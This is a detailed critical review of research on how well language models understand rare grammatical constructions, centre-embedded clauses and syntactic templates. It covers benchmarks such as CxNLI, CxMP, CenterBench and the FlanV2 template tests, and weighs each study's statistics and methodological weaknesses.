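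All five models did much worse on the second set. The paper's summary reports a drop of over 40 per cent. With no examples in the prompt, that figure fits only o1-preview, which fell by 44 percentage points, while GPT-4o fell by 30 and Llama 3 70B by 22. With three examples, the drops ranged from 38 to 48 points, because the examples helped most models on the first set but did little on the second. To save money, the researchers ran o1-preview on only part of the first set, so its drop is less certain than GPT-4o's. This does not affect its score on the second set, which was 46 per cent.

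The gap persisted across different prompts. Across seven wordings with three examples, GPT-4o scored between 92 and 96 per cent on the first set and between 46 and 57 per cent on the second. Asking it to explain its answer step by step made almost no difference to its score on the first set but lowered its score on the second from 58 to 43 per cent. o1-preview, a reasoning model, also did worse than GPT-4o, so writing out intermediate steps does not seem to have helped these 2024 models.

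### Whether 99 items are enough

With 99 items, a score of 58 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too wide to rank GPT-4o and o1-preview with confidence, but the drop from the first set is three times that margin.

The researchers used a Bayesian analysis to address the question of sample size. They began by assuming a 99 per cent probability that a model does equally well on both sets and a 1 per cent probability that it does worse on the second. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the model does worse than if it does equally well. The factor was 2,684 for Llama, about 360 million for GPT-4o and far higher for o1-preview. Multiplying Llama's factor by the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 27 to 1 that it does worse. For the human annotators, the factor was 4.3, so the probability of a real decline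 is about 4 per cent.

This answers the worry about chance well, but it treats people and models separately, so it doesn't directly compare their losses. GPT-4o lost 23 points more than the annotators, which by a rough calculation is about 3.5 standard errors. It is harder to tell whether the second set measures what the researchers say it does.

### Annotators, labels and frequency

The human scores are agreement rates between annotators, all of whom co-wrote the paper. They revised the first set of questions until a second annotator agreed with 90 per cent of the original answers, so the editing partly accounts for that score. For the second set, annotators agreed on 83 per cent of the finished items. Readers with no part in the project might have scored lower on both sets.

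However, disputed answers cannot explain the whole drop. The second annotator disagreed with about 17 of the 99 answers, and GPT-4o got about 42 wrong. Even if all 17 disputed items were among GPT-4o's errors, it would have been right on only 70 per cent of the others.

The errors may not all have the same cause. After "I bought the apples fresh", GPT-4o judged "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" a contradiction. The resultative meaning would produce this answer, because apples that became fresh through buying were not fresh already. Other items are less revealing. One pairs a sentence about a man who spoke to some workers with "He changed locations by speaking", and the expected answer is contradiction. A model that answered "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't say whether he moved would be marked wrong, even though it hadn't confused speaking with motion. Overall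 accuracy doesn't separate these two kinds of error, so the share of wrong answers that match the more entrenched meaning would better test the researchers' explanation.

They also describe the errors as a failure to reason about causes, with implications for AI safety. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model might misread the grammar and still know that buying apples doesn't make them fresh. The experiment did not test that knowledge separately.

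The biggest gap is that the researchers assumed, without measuring, that the second set's constructions were less common. They had no access to the models' training data and no corpus with these constructions marked. They concede that some of the broader patterns are frequent, and "I use a mouse with my left hand" does not seem to be a rarer kind of sentence than "Samsung flooded the market with advertising". *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks* (2025) argues that evaluations should account for how common the relevant patterns are in training data, which CxNLI cannot yet do. As with the cappuccino sentence, a text search would not be enough, so someone would have to classify a sample of sentences by meaning. Until then, the results are better evidence that models struggle when one form has two possible meanings than that they struggle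 with rare constructions.

### Training on constructional inference: ConTest-NLI

Models might fail on the second set because they have had little practice at this sort of inference. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, tested this by generating a training set, ConTest-NLI, for the same eight common constructions. For each construction, it has 4,000 items, built from at least eight templates and filled with words of medium frequency. "The artist filled the gallery with vibrant paintings", for example, comes with one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. A construction's training and test items share no verbs.

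One of the researchers checked 100 items by hand and found that 99 contained the intended construction and 94 had the right answer. Many items were repetitive or too easy, with a correct inference that almost restated the original sentence.

The researchers then trained two small models on this data. GPT-4o was too expensive to train, so they gave it three examples in the prompt instead. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two earlier sets.

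| Model | CxNLI before | CxNLI after | Distinction before | Distinction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 91 | 64 | 65 |

Training clearly helped with the common constructions. On the second set, the largest gain was six points, or about six items, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's starting score was also six points higher here than in the original study, so differences of this size can arise without training.

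Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and have a fundamental limitation in abstraction. But the training data contained only the entrenched constructions. A model trained on thousands of resultatives and no depictives has had no chance to learn what separates them, and might even have become more likely to interpret a sentence as describing a result. The experiment shows that training on the common meaning doesn't carry over to the less common one. Testing whether models can learn the distinction would require training them on both meanings and testing them on new verbs.

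### Constructional meaning without labels: CxMP

The labels may have confused the smaller models in these studies. CxMP, a minimal-pair benchmark that Oba and Sugawara released in February 2026, avoids this problem. It has about 43,000 pairs, which GPT-5 generated from templates.

After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model should assign a higher probability to "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" than to the same sentence ending in *Nancy*. Another pair of sentences tests who received the receipt, and other versions swap the two names. A model that always chose the first name, or always chose Gianna, would get half the items right.

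Oba and Sugawara found such shortcuts when they tested OLMo 2 models at different points in training. The models first answered roughly at random, then developed a bias towards particular answers, and later partly lost it. Their BLiMP scores levelled off at around 80 per cent after about 50 billion tokens, while their CxMP scores kept rising slowly until the end of training. The study of *let alone* also found that models learned grammatical form before meaning.

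Further training to follow instructions generally improved the scores of Llama 3.1 models on constructions without fixed words, such as caused motion, but lowered them on *let alone* and on sentences like "The harder you work, the stronger you become".

Larger Pythia models did better than smaller ones on most constructions. One exception was the construction in "kicked at the ball", which leaves open whether the foot made contact. CxMP tests whether a model recognises this uncertainty. The exception may be due more to the questions than to the models, because the majority of human judges chose the intended answer for only 68 per cent of these items, compared with at least 97 per cent for every other construction. CxNLI covers the same construction but only tests whether the ball, or its equivalent, was the target. GPT-3.5 got 92 per cent of those items right, its best result for any construction.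 How well a model appears to understand a construction can therefore depend on which part of the meaning is tested.

Oba and Sugawara also replaced the main words with invented ones in four constructions, including the resultative, while keeping words like *the* and endings like *-ed*. Accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The model evidently got much of the meaning from familiar words and only a little from the form. People in an earlier experiment could interpret sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax", but nobody tested people on the CxMP items with invented words, so the comparison with humans is indirect.

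CxMP includes resultatives but not depictives. It therefore cannot confirm or contradict the drop in the second CxNLI experiment.

### Newer models and invented words

No one seems to have published a rerun of CxNLI-Distinction on 2026 models. The closest evidence is from *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, can extend a construction to a new word and avoid doing so when they shouldn't.

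The first experiment used nouns for containers and their contents. English speakers readily say "drank the bottle" when they mean the wine, but rarely "broke the wine" when they mean the bottle. Each test item introduced an invented noun in four sentences that made clear what kind of thing it was, and models then chose between two endings. A container stands for its contents in "Then he sipped the glempkit", and a substance stands for its container in "Then he chipped the tropmir". Two human annotators chose the first type 94 per cent of the time, Qwen3-32B 85 per cent and GPT-5.4 75 per cent. Three smaller instruction-tuned models were close to 50 per cent.

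The second experiment tested whether models avoid phrasings that people avoid. People say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. One explanation is statistical preemption, in which speakers who keep hearing one form where another would make sense infer that the other is not available. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models and people put the adjective before the noun. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg.

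| Adjective | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, like *asleep* | 22.5 | 62.5 | 20 |
| Familiar, like *sleeping* | 95.0 | 97.5 | 78 |
| Invented, like *asneld* | 75.0 | 70.0 | 62 |
| Invented, like *blelming* | 65.0 | 57.5 | 88 |

GPT-5.4 avoided the odd form about as often as people did when the words were familiar. When the words were invented, people were still somewhat reluctant to say "the asneld cat", but GPT-5.4 did not avoid it. It could tell the two types of invented adjective apart when asked directly, so it recognised the category but did not apply the restriction. The comparison with people is only approximate, because they produced their own sentences while the models chose between two. GPT-5.4's slight preference in the wrong direction also amounts to only four of the 40 items.

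Bonial and colleagues argue that learning to avoid odd phrases is harder because a model's training text contains the sentences people wrote, but not the ones they avoided. That could also be relevant to CxNLI-Distinction, where a model has to avoid giving a resultative meaning to a sentence that has the resultative form. But avoiding an odd phrase is different from interpreting an ordinary one, and "I bought the apples fresh" contains no invented words. GPT-5.4 might well interpret it correctly. The original 99 items have been public since 2025 and could be in newer models' training data, so a fair test would need new sentences.

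## Clauses nested inside clauses: CenterBench

"The cat that the dog chased hissed" has one clause, "that the dog chased", in the middle of another, "The cat hissed". Linguists call this centre-embedding. A writer can repeat the step, and each repetition adds one noun and one verb:

- **Level 1:** The cat [that the dog chased] hissed.
- **Level 2:** The cat [that the dog [that the farmer fed] chased] hissed.
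- **Level 3:** The cat [that the dog [that the farmer [that the vet phoned] fed] chased] hissed.

The level 3 sentence is easiest to understand from the middle, where the last noun is followed by the first verb. The vet phoned the farmer, who is named just before this clause. Removing the clause leaves the level 2 sentence, in which the farmer fed the dog. Removing the clause about the farmer leaves level 1, in which the dog chased the cat and the cat hissed. The nouns therefore pair with the verbs in reverse order, and a reader has to remember four nouns before reaching any verb.

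Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples of repeated centre-embedding from seven European languages. None went deeper than three levels, and repeated centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. Karlsson found no sentences with the pattern of "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", where the rat and the cat are each the object of the verb in the clause that describes it. The level 2 sentence above has the same pattern. A collection of 119 examples cannot show how often this pattern occurs in a model's pretraining corpus, which probably contains at least a few cases because linguists quote them.

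### Swapping the verbs

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a benchmark of 360 centre-embedded sentences. It is designed to distinguish analysing a sentence from guessing, as when a model answers that the dog chased the cat just because dogs chase cats. Half the sentences describe plausible events and half implausible ones, with 30 of each at each of six levels of embedding.

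GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". For the implausible ones, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 list typical verbs for each noun, such as *neighed* for a horse. A program then chose several nouns and gave each one a verb from the next noun's list, and the last noun a verb from the first noun's list. For example, it used a bicycle, an airplane and a train to produce "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The researchers checked the sentences by hand and fixed problems such as a dog chasing a cat after a boy has caught the dog.

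The benchmark has six questions about each noun. The examples here are for "The dog that the mailman startled barked".

| Difficulty | Type | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Action | What did the mailman do? | Startled the dog |
| Easy | Agent | Who startled the dog? | The mailman |
| Medium | Count | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
| Medium | Nested dependency | What did the entity that was startled do? | Barked |
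| Hard | Causes | What series of events led to the dog's action? | The mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | Consequence | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | The dog barked |

A level 1 sentence has two nouns and so 12 questions, while a level 6 sentence has seven nouns and 42 questions. CenterBench has 9,720 questions in all.

### Results without written reasoning

Madhusudan and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, instructing them to reply with only the short answer. Averaged over all question types, accuracy was about 80 per cent at level 1. At level 6, it ranged from 24 per cent for Gemini on implausible sentences to 52 per cent for Claude on plausible ones. Some of this decline occurs because sentences at higher levels contain more nouns. A model guessing who startled the dog has only one other noun to choose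 from at level 1, but six at level 6.

Plausibility mattered most for the easy questions. Across all levels, the models answered 78.8 per cent of action questions correctly for plausible sentences and 51.2 per cent for implausible ones. For agent questions, the figures were 74.6 and 59.5 per cent. The average gap on easy questions grew from about 2 percentage points at level 1 to 31 at level 4, then stayed near 30. This fits the researchers' explanation that when the structure becomes hard to follow, models rely more on what usually happens.

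The paper summarises the plausibility gap with an average and a set of medians that look inconsistent. The average gap at level 6, across all three models and all six question types, is just over 9 points, although the scores in the paper's own tables give about 11. The median gap is 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. According to the paper, each model's median is taken over 36 gaps, one for each question type at each level.

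That description is hard to reconcile with Claude's scores. Claude's average gap over all levels and question types was under 8 points, because the large gaps were mostly in the easy questions at deeper levels and most of the others were close to zero. With a few large values and many small ones, the median should be lower than the average. The researchers may instead have subtracted the median implausible score from the median plausible score, which can give a very different number. The averages are the safer guide to the size of the effect.

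The pattern reversed for questions about consequences, where the models scored 20.4 per cent on implausible sentences and 14.8 per cent on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think that a familiar story led the models to guess a likely outcome instead of following the events in the sentence. But the low scores suggest that the question was ambiguous. In a long chain of events, "the consequence of the mailman's involvement" could mean the next event, the final one or everything that followed.

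The level 1 results also suggest that the wording caused errors. On plausible sentences with a single nested clause, Claude answered 99.2 per cent of the easy questions correctly but only 44.5 per cent of the hard ones. It evidently understood who had done what but often failed to give the answer the hard questions required.

### Results with written reasoning

The researchers then let the models reason in writing before answering. They turned on a setting for Claude and Gemini, and used R1, a separate reasoning model, for DeepSeek. The table shows percentage accuracy at level 6.

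| Model and difficulty | Plausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, easy | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Claude, medium | 55.7 | 84.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude, hard | 18.0 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 60.8 |
| Gemini, easy | 54.6 | 79.1 | 32.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemini, medium | 46.7 | 75.8 | 34.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemini, hard | 7.2 | 32.7 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
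| DeepSeek, easy | 45.6 | 89.5 | 20.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek, medium | 55.6 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek, hard | 18.8 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 34.3 |

Reasoning raised every score in the table. On easy questions, it reduced Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3, and it narrowed the gap for Gemini and DeepSeek too. On hard questions, the gap widened for Gemini and DeepSeek because they had scored poorly on both kinds of sentence without reasoning.

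With reasoning, Claude got 60.8 per cent of the hard questions about implausible sentences right at level 6 and 58.3 per cent at level 1, so six levels of nesting can hardly explain the low score at level 6. This counts against the conclusion Madhusudan and colleagues draw from the level 6 score, that reasoning cannot fully overcome a basic limit on processing structure.

Reasoning also lowered some medium scores. At level 1, Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences fell from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent and Gemini's from 100 to 80. The researchers blame overthinking. One of their examples asks how many entities are in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The reasoning models counted the case and answered four, but the answer key has three. Four is a reasonable answer, and the paper's discussion calls it correct. The scores may have fallen mainly on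 implausible sentences because many of them contain extra nouns, in phrases like "delivered mail" and "blared the siren at".

Another example is a level 4 sentence whose nouns are, in order, a waiter, a mailman, a teacher, a police officer and a photographer. The verbs all come after the nouns: "seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail". Paired correctly, they mean that the photographer seated the police officer, who photographed the teacher, who read rights to the mailman. When asked who read rights to the mailman, Gemini gave no answer. The correct answer is the teacher. Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as a refusal to report something implausible. But if Gemini's written reasoning is an accurate record, it seems to have made a simpler mistake. It took "the photographer seated" to mean that the photographer was sitting down, so it paired the next verbs with the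 wrong nouns and concluded that the police officer read rights to the teacher. On that reading, nobody read rights to the mailman. World knowledge may have made the mistake more likely, since reading people their rights is a police officer's job.

Other studies also find that reasoning helps with nesting, though not for every model. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models on several difficult structures, including level 2 sentences. Reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the level 2 sentences from 25 to 86 per cent, but lowered the smallest Qwen model's by 27 points. GPT-5 and o3 scored 98 per cent with little reasoning and did not improve with more. A later version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) reports that o1 often succeeded with complex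 centre-embedding, and speculates that o1 outperformed models such as GPT-4 because of its written reasoning.

The benefit of more reasoning depends on the sentence structure as well. Amouyal and colleagues also used garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. More reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on these sentences from 32 to 87 per cent. The expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is *no*, but the sentence doesn't rule out that he did, so some of the errors are debatable.

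In the CxNLI experiments, by contrast, reasoning did not seem to help models distinguish "I bought the apples fresh" from "He hammered the metal flat". This may be because a model can untangle a nested sentence by removing one clause at a time, but no similar procedure shows whether buying apples makes them fresh. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), part of a wider dispute over competence and performance, says there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle centre-embedding. Claude's results suggest that it can, if written reasoning counts as extra time and memory.

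### Differences between the two sets of sentences

Madhusudan and colleagues anticipate the objection that their sentences are artificial, and reply that the implausible events could still happen. That is true of a doctor delivering mail, but not of a train pedalling past an airplane. They also concede that deep nesting is rare in real text, and compare the benchmark to an engineering stress test, which uses extreme conditions to show where something fails. The comparison is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of whether models have learned a general rule, but it does not make the scores a useful guide to how well models read ordinary text.

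Another objection is that the swap changes word associations as well as plausibility. *Doctor* and *prescribed* often appear together, so a model could connect them without considering what doctors do. The researchers say they intended this, because how often words occur together is the strongest predictor of how plausible people find a combination. That reply is reasonable if the question is only whether models rely on something besides grammar, but the experiment cannot show whether they used knowledge of the world or just a familiar pairing of words.

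The two sets of sentences also use different nouns and verbs, which is a more serious problem. One plausible level 6 sentence ends "saw barked at chased startled pecked nudged rolled", while an implausible one ends "crawled toward stung paddled toward scavenged from dive-bombed basked toward neighed". The second has rarer verbs, and its many prepositions make it harder to see where one verb phrase stops and the next begins. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. Nested dependency questions also require a model to match nouns with verbs, but their gap was only 1.8 points, which adds to this doubt.

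Madhusudan and colleagues considered using the same nouns in both sets but could not find enough suitable verbs for chains of up to seven nouns. However, their existing verb lists would have allowed a closer match. For example, one implausible sentence is "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Without the swap, the program would have produced "The horse that the elephant trumpeted at neighed", which is plausible and contains the same words.

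### Comparisons with people

The researchers also tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of the first four levels. Three people read each sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns. Their accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83 per cent at level 1, 67 at level 2, 39 at level 3 and 72 at level 4. Accuracy was the same for both sentences at level 1, higher for the plausible sentence at levels 2 and 4, and higher for the implausible sentence at level 3.

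Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to grammar when they can't rely on meaning. But each percentage comes from 18 answers by three people about a single sentence, so an awkward sentence or a careless reader could easily have produced the rise at level 4. The pilot is too small to establish a human plausibility gap to compare with the models', or to show that people and models respond differently to nesting depth.

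Amouyal and colleagues collected far more human data, with ten people for each combination of sentence and question. On level 2 sentences, people answered correctly 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 98 per cent for GPT-5. But the conditions were much harder for the people, who saw one word at a time for 0.4 seconds each and had five seconds to answer. The models had the whole sentence available.

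With more time, people can do much better. Shormani (2024), in *Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT*, sent "The man that the soldier that the thief slapped deceived died" to 15 advanced learners of English and gave them 24 hours to say what each person did. Ten got all three parts right. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly said that the man died but wrongly said that the soldier did the slapping and the thief did the deceiving.

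One answer to one sentence is far too little evidence for Shormani's conclusion that the human brain surpasses ChatGPT at this task. One of the 15 participants made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model in October 2024.

GPT-4 did much better. Daniel Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) tested models on sentences with one to four levels of nesting by asking which noun went with which verb. According to Madhusudan and colleagues, GPT-4 remained accurate up to three or four levels. They point out that Hardt did not control for plausibility, so we can't tell from the scores how much GPT-4 relied on it.

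Hardt's results and CenterBench's are less contradictory than they seem. Amouyal and colleagues note that Hardt's models scored almost perfectly when the prompt included examples. CenterBench's prompts gave detailed rules for the form of each answer but no worked examples, and two thirds of its questions were medium or hard. On easy questions about plausible sentences, which are closest to Hardt's, Claude scored 84 per cent at level 3 and 87 per cent at level 4 even without reasoning.

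Examples have helped models in other tests of nesting. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments on whether models choose the right verb form in nested sentences. Without examples, several transformers were almost perfect when the inner noun stood next to its verb, but fell below chance when a three-word phrase separated them. Both versions of another model, Chinchilla, improved significantly with eight examples in the prompt.

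### What a newer test would need

There appear to be no CenterBench results for 2026 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning answered more than 90 per cent of the easy questions correctly at every level, so testing a current model on them would probably provide little information. The hard questions leave more room for improvement, but they would need clearer wording first.

A new test would also need a version of each sentence without nesting. CenterBench lacks one, so it cannot separate the effect of nesting from the effect of having to track seven nouns and seven verbs. Amouyal and colleagues included this control at level 2, comparing "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" with "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". Strong models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, did about equally well on both, which suggests that nesting at this depth caused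 them little trouble. But the test question was always about the innermost clause, where the noun and its verb are side by side.

The same control would work at greater depths. "The vet phoned the farmer that fed the dog that chased the cat that hissed" uses the same words and describes the same events as the level 3 sentence about the cat. If a model answered questions about this version correctly but failed on the nested one, neither the words nor the number of events could explain the difference.

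## Sentence patterns unusual for their subject: the syntax and domain tests

Repeated centre-embedding is rare in every kind of text, but many sentence patterns are common for one subject and rare for another. Questions about geography often have the same form as "Where is Paris located?", but few questions about food do. A model could learn to infer the subject, and so the kind of answer, from the form without working out what the question means. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with a model that answered "France" both to the Paris question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

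A pattern can be common overall but rare for most subjects. Suppose that 2 per cent of the questions in a model's training data have this form and 4 per cent are about geography. If 40 per cent of the geography questions have the form, they make up 1.6 per cent of all questions (0.04 × 0.40), or four fifths of the questions with that form. Only about one question in 240 on other subjects has it. The pattern would look common in an overall count, but a question about food in this form would be unusual, and a model that relied on the form would predict a country as the answer.

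Shaib and colleagues call a sentence pattern spuriously predictive of a subject, or domain, when it is significantly more frequent in that domain than in the training data as a whole. In the example, its frequency is 40 per cent in the domain and 2 per cent overall. The correlation is spurious because the form of a question does not determine whether an answer is correct.

### Syntactic templates

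The patterns in this research are syntactic templates. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines these as sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template, although the only word they share is *a*.

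The 2024 study compared the templates in OLMo-7B's writing with a 10-billion-token sample of its pretraining corpus. About 75 per cent of the templates matched common sequences in the sample, while 34 per cent of other sequences did. Some kinds of writing also repeat templates more than others. At least one frequent six-word template appeared in 83 per cent of human-written medical reviews, but in only 36 per cent of news summaries written by humans.

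Models also seem to use a narrower range of structures than people do. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or the titles of forum questions, and had them write the rest. On most measures of complexity, the models' sentences varied less than the human ones and included fewer extreme cases. This shows that models seldom produce unusual structures, but it doesn't show that they misread them.

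### Five versions of a prompt

Researchers were looking for shortcuts based on sentence structure well before the 2025 test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote inference items on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT, a leading model at the time, did very poorly on them. The 2025 test instead breaks the meaning of a prompt while keeping its structure.

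| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | Changed | Kept |

The exact version uses the wording from training, and the disfluent version uses random words with the right parts of speech. The researchers test each version twice, once with a template that belongs to the subject (in-domain) and once with a template from another subject (cross-domain). Each explanation of a model's behaviour predicts a different set of scores.

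| What the model relies on | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the prompt | High except on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| Memorised pairs, such as Paris and France | High on all five | High on all five |
| Memorised prompts | High on exact only | Not needed |
| Particular words | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low |
| The template | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

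The answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a model that had only memorised the link between Paris and France would give the same answer. Only a drop in the cross-domain scores suggests that the model is relying on the template.

### Building the correlation into a model

In their main experiment, Shaib and colleagues deliberately created the correlation. They took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as Paris and France, and sorted them into 17 types, including country, genre and occupation. Each type had its own template. Facts about countries took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples, then tested whether the models could complete the sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned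 models.

| Model and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

On the exact, synonym and antonym versions, the models scored 90 to 94 per cent with the right template and 37 to 54 points lower with another type's template. The largest model lost the most on the exact version, so size did not remove the effect. The base models lost 45 to 57 points on the same versions, so instruction tuning did not remove it either. However, larger models did better on in-domain paraphrases.

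The scores on the disfluent prompts do not fit the explanation. These prompts keep the template, so a model that relied on parts of speech alone should do well on them, but accuracy was only 13 to 24 per cent. The result for the nonsense question about Paris is atypical, and Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, overstates the results in reporting that models often answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense.

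The models may instead have recognised a pattern of small grammatical words. The antonym version of the country template, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", keeps *is*, *to*, *a* and *with* from the original. The disfluent version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only *to*. The antonym version is also a poor test of whether models detect a change in meaning, because lacking a detachment is much the same as having an association.

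The 13-billion-parameter model lost 37 points on the antonym version and 51 on the synonym version. From this, Shaib and colleagues suggest that it relied more on syntax when the meaning was less clear, but a model that relies more on the template should lose more points when the template changes.

A larger problem is that the sentences never specify which fact the model should give. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that words like *located* would not reveal the subject. But Paris has a "fundamental association" with a country, a continent and many other things, and the template was the only clue in training to which one was wanted, so relying on it was the right strategy.

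Some of the cross-domain errors are reasonable for the same reason. One test sentence, in the template for facts about what kind of thing something is, began "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The model wrote *province* instead of the expected answer, *Spain*. The experiment shows convincingly that a model can learn to link a sentence form with a type of answer, but not that the form would override a clear question, such as "What food do they eat in Paris?"

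### Tests of existing models

To look for the effect in models they had not trained, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of datasets that present each task through a fixed set of instruction templates. They focused on Sentiment140, where the model labels the mood of a tweet, and e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They did not know which combinations of item and template each model had been trained on, so they inferred this from its answers. A combination counted as in-domain if the model got the item right with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it got the item wrong. The table gives in-domain and then cross-domain accuracy, in per cent.

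| Dataset and model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Sentiment, Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| Sentiment, GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| Sentiment, GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| Inference, OLMo-2-7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
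| Inference, Llama-4-Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
| Inference, GPT-4o-mini | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 16 → 6 |
| Inference, GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

Most of the synonym scores fall sharply, but the way the researchers sorted the prompts could produce this on its own. If a template is confusing, the model will tend to fail with its exact wording, so those prompts count as cross-domain, and it will probably fail with a close synonym too. The same happens if a tweet is hard to label with certain wordings. We should therefore expect the synonym scores to fall even if the model has learned no link between template and subject.

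Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on both datasets, so its results matter most. On sentiment, it did well on in-domain synonyms but scored 46 per cent on antonyms and 15 per cent on disfluent prompts. Under the researchers' scheme, that looks more like reliance on particular words than on the template.

Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the inference items barely changed between templates. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised the items, but memorisation should give high scores on every version, and Llama scored 84 per cent on synonyms and only 53 per cent on antonyms. Its scores would also barely change if it worked out the answer from the two sentences and tolerated changes to the instruction. None of the explanations fits the sentiment results, where Llama's score on antonyms fell by 45 points but its score on synonyms was a low 33 per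 cent with both kinds of template.

The expected answer to a broken instruction is also less suspicious here than in the experiment with Wikipedia facts, because the prompt still contains the tweet, and often the possible labels, so a reader could guess the task. The 2021 study *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* found that models learned no better from proper instructions than from irrelevant ones. GPT-4o scored 89 per cent on disfluent inference prompts and 44 per cent on synonyms, so something other than the meaning or the template must have affected its results.

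The samples may also have been very small. Llama's four in-domain scores on sentiment are all multiples of one sixth, and GPT-4o-mini's are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if Llama had been scored on six prompts and GPT-4o-mini on eight.

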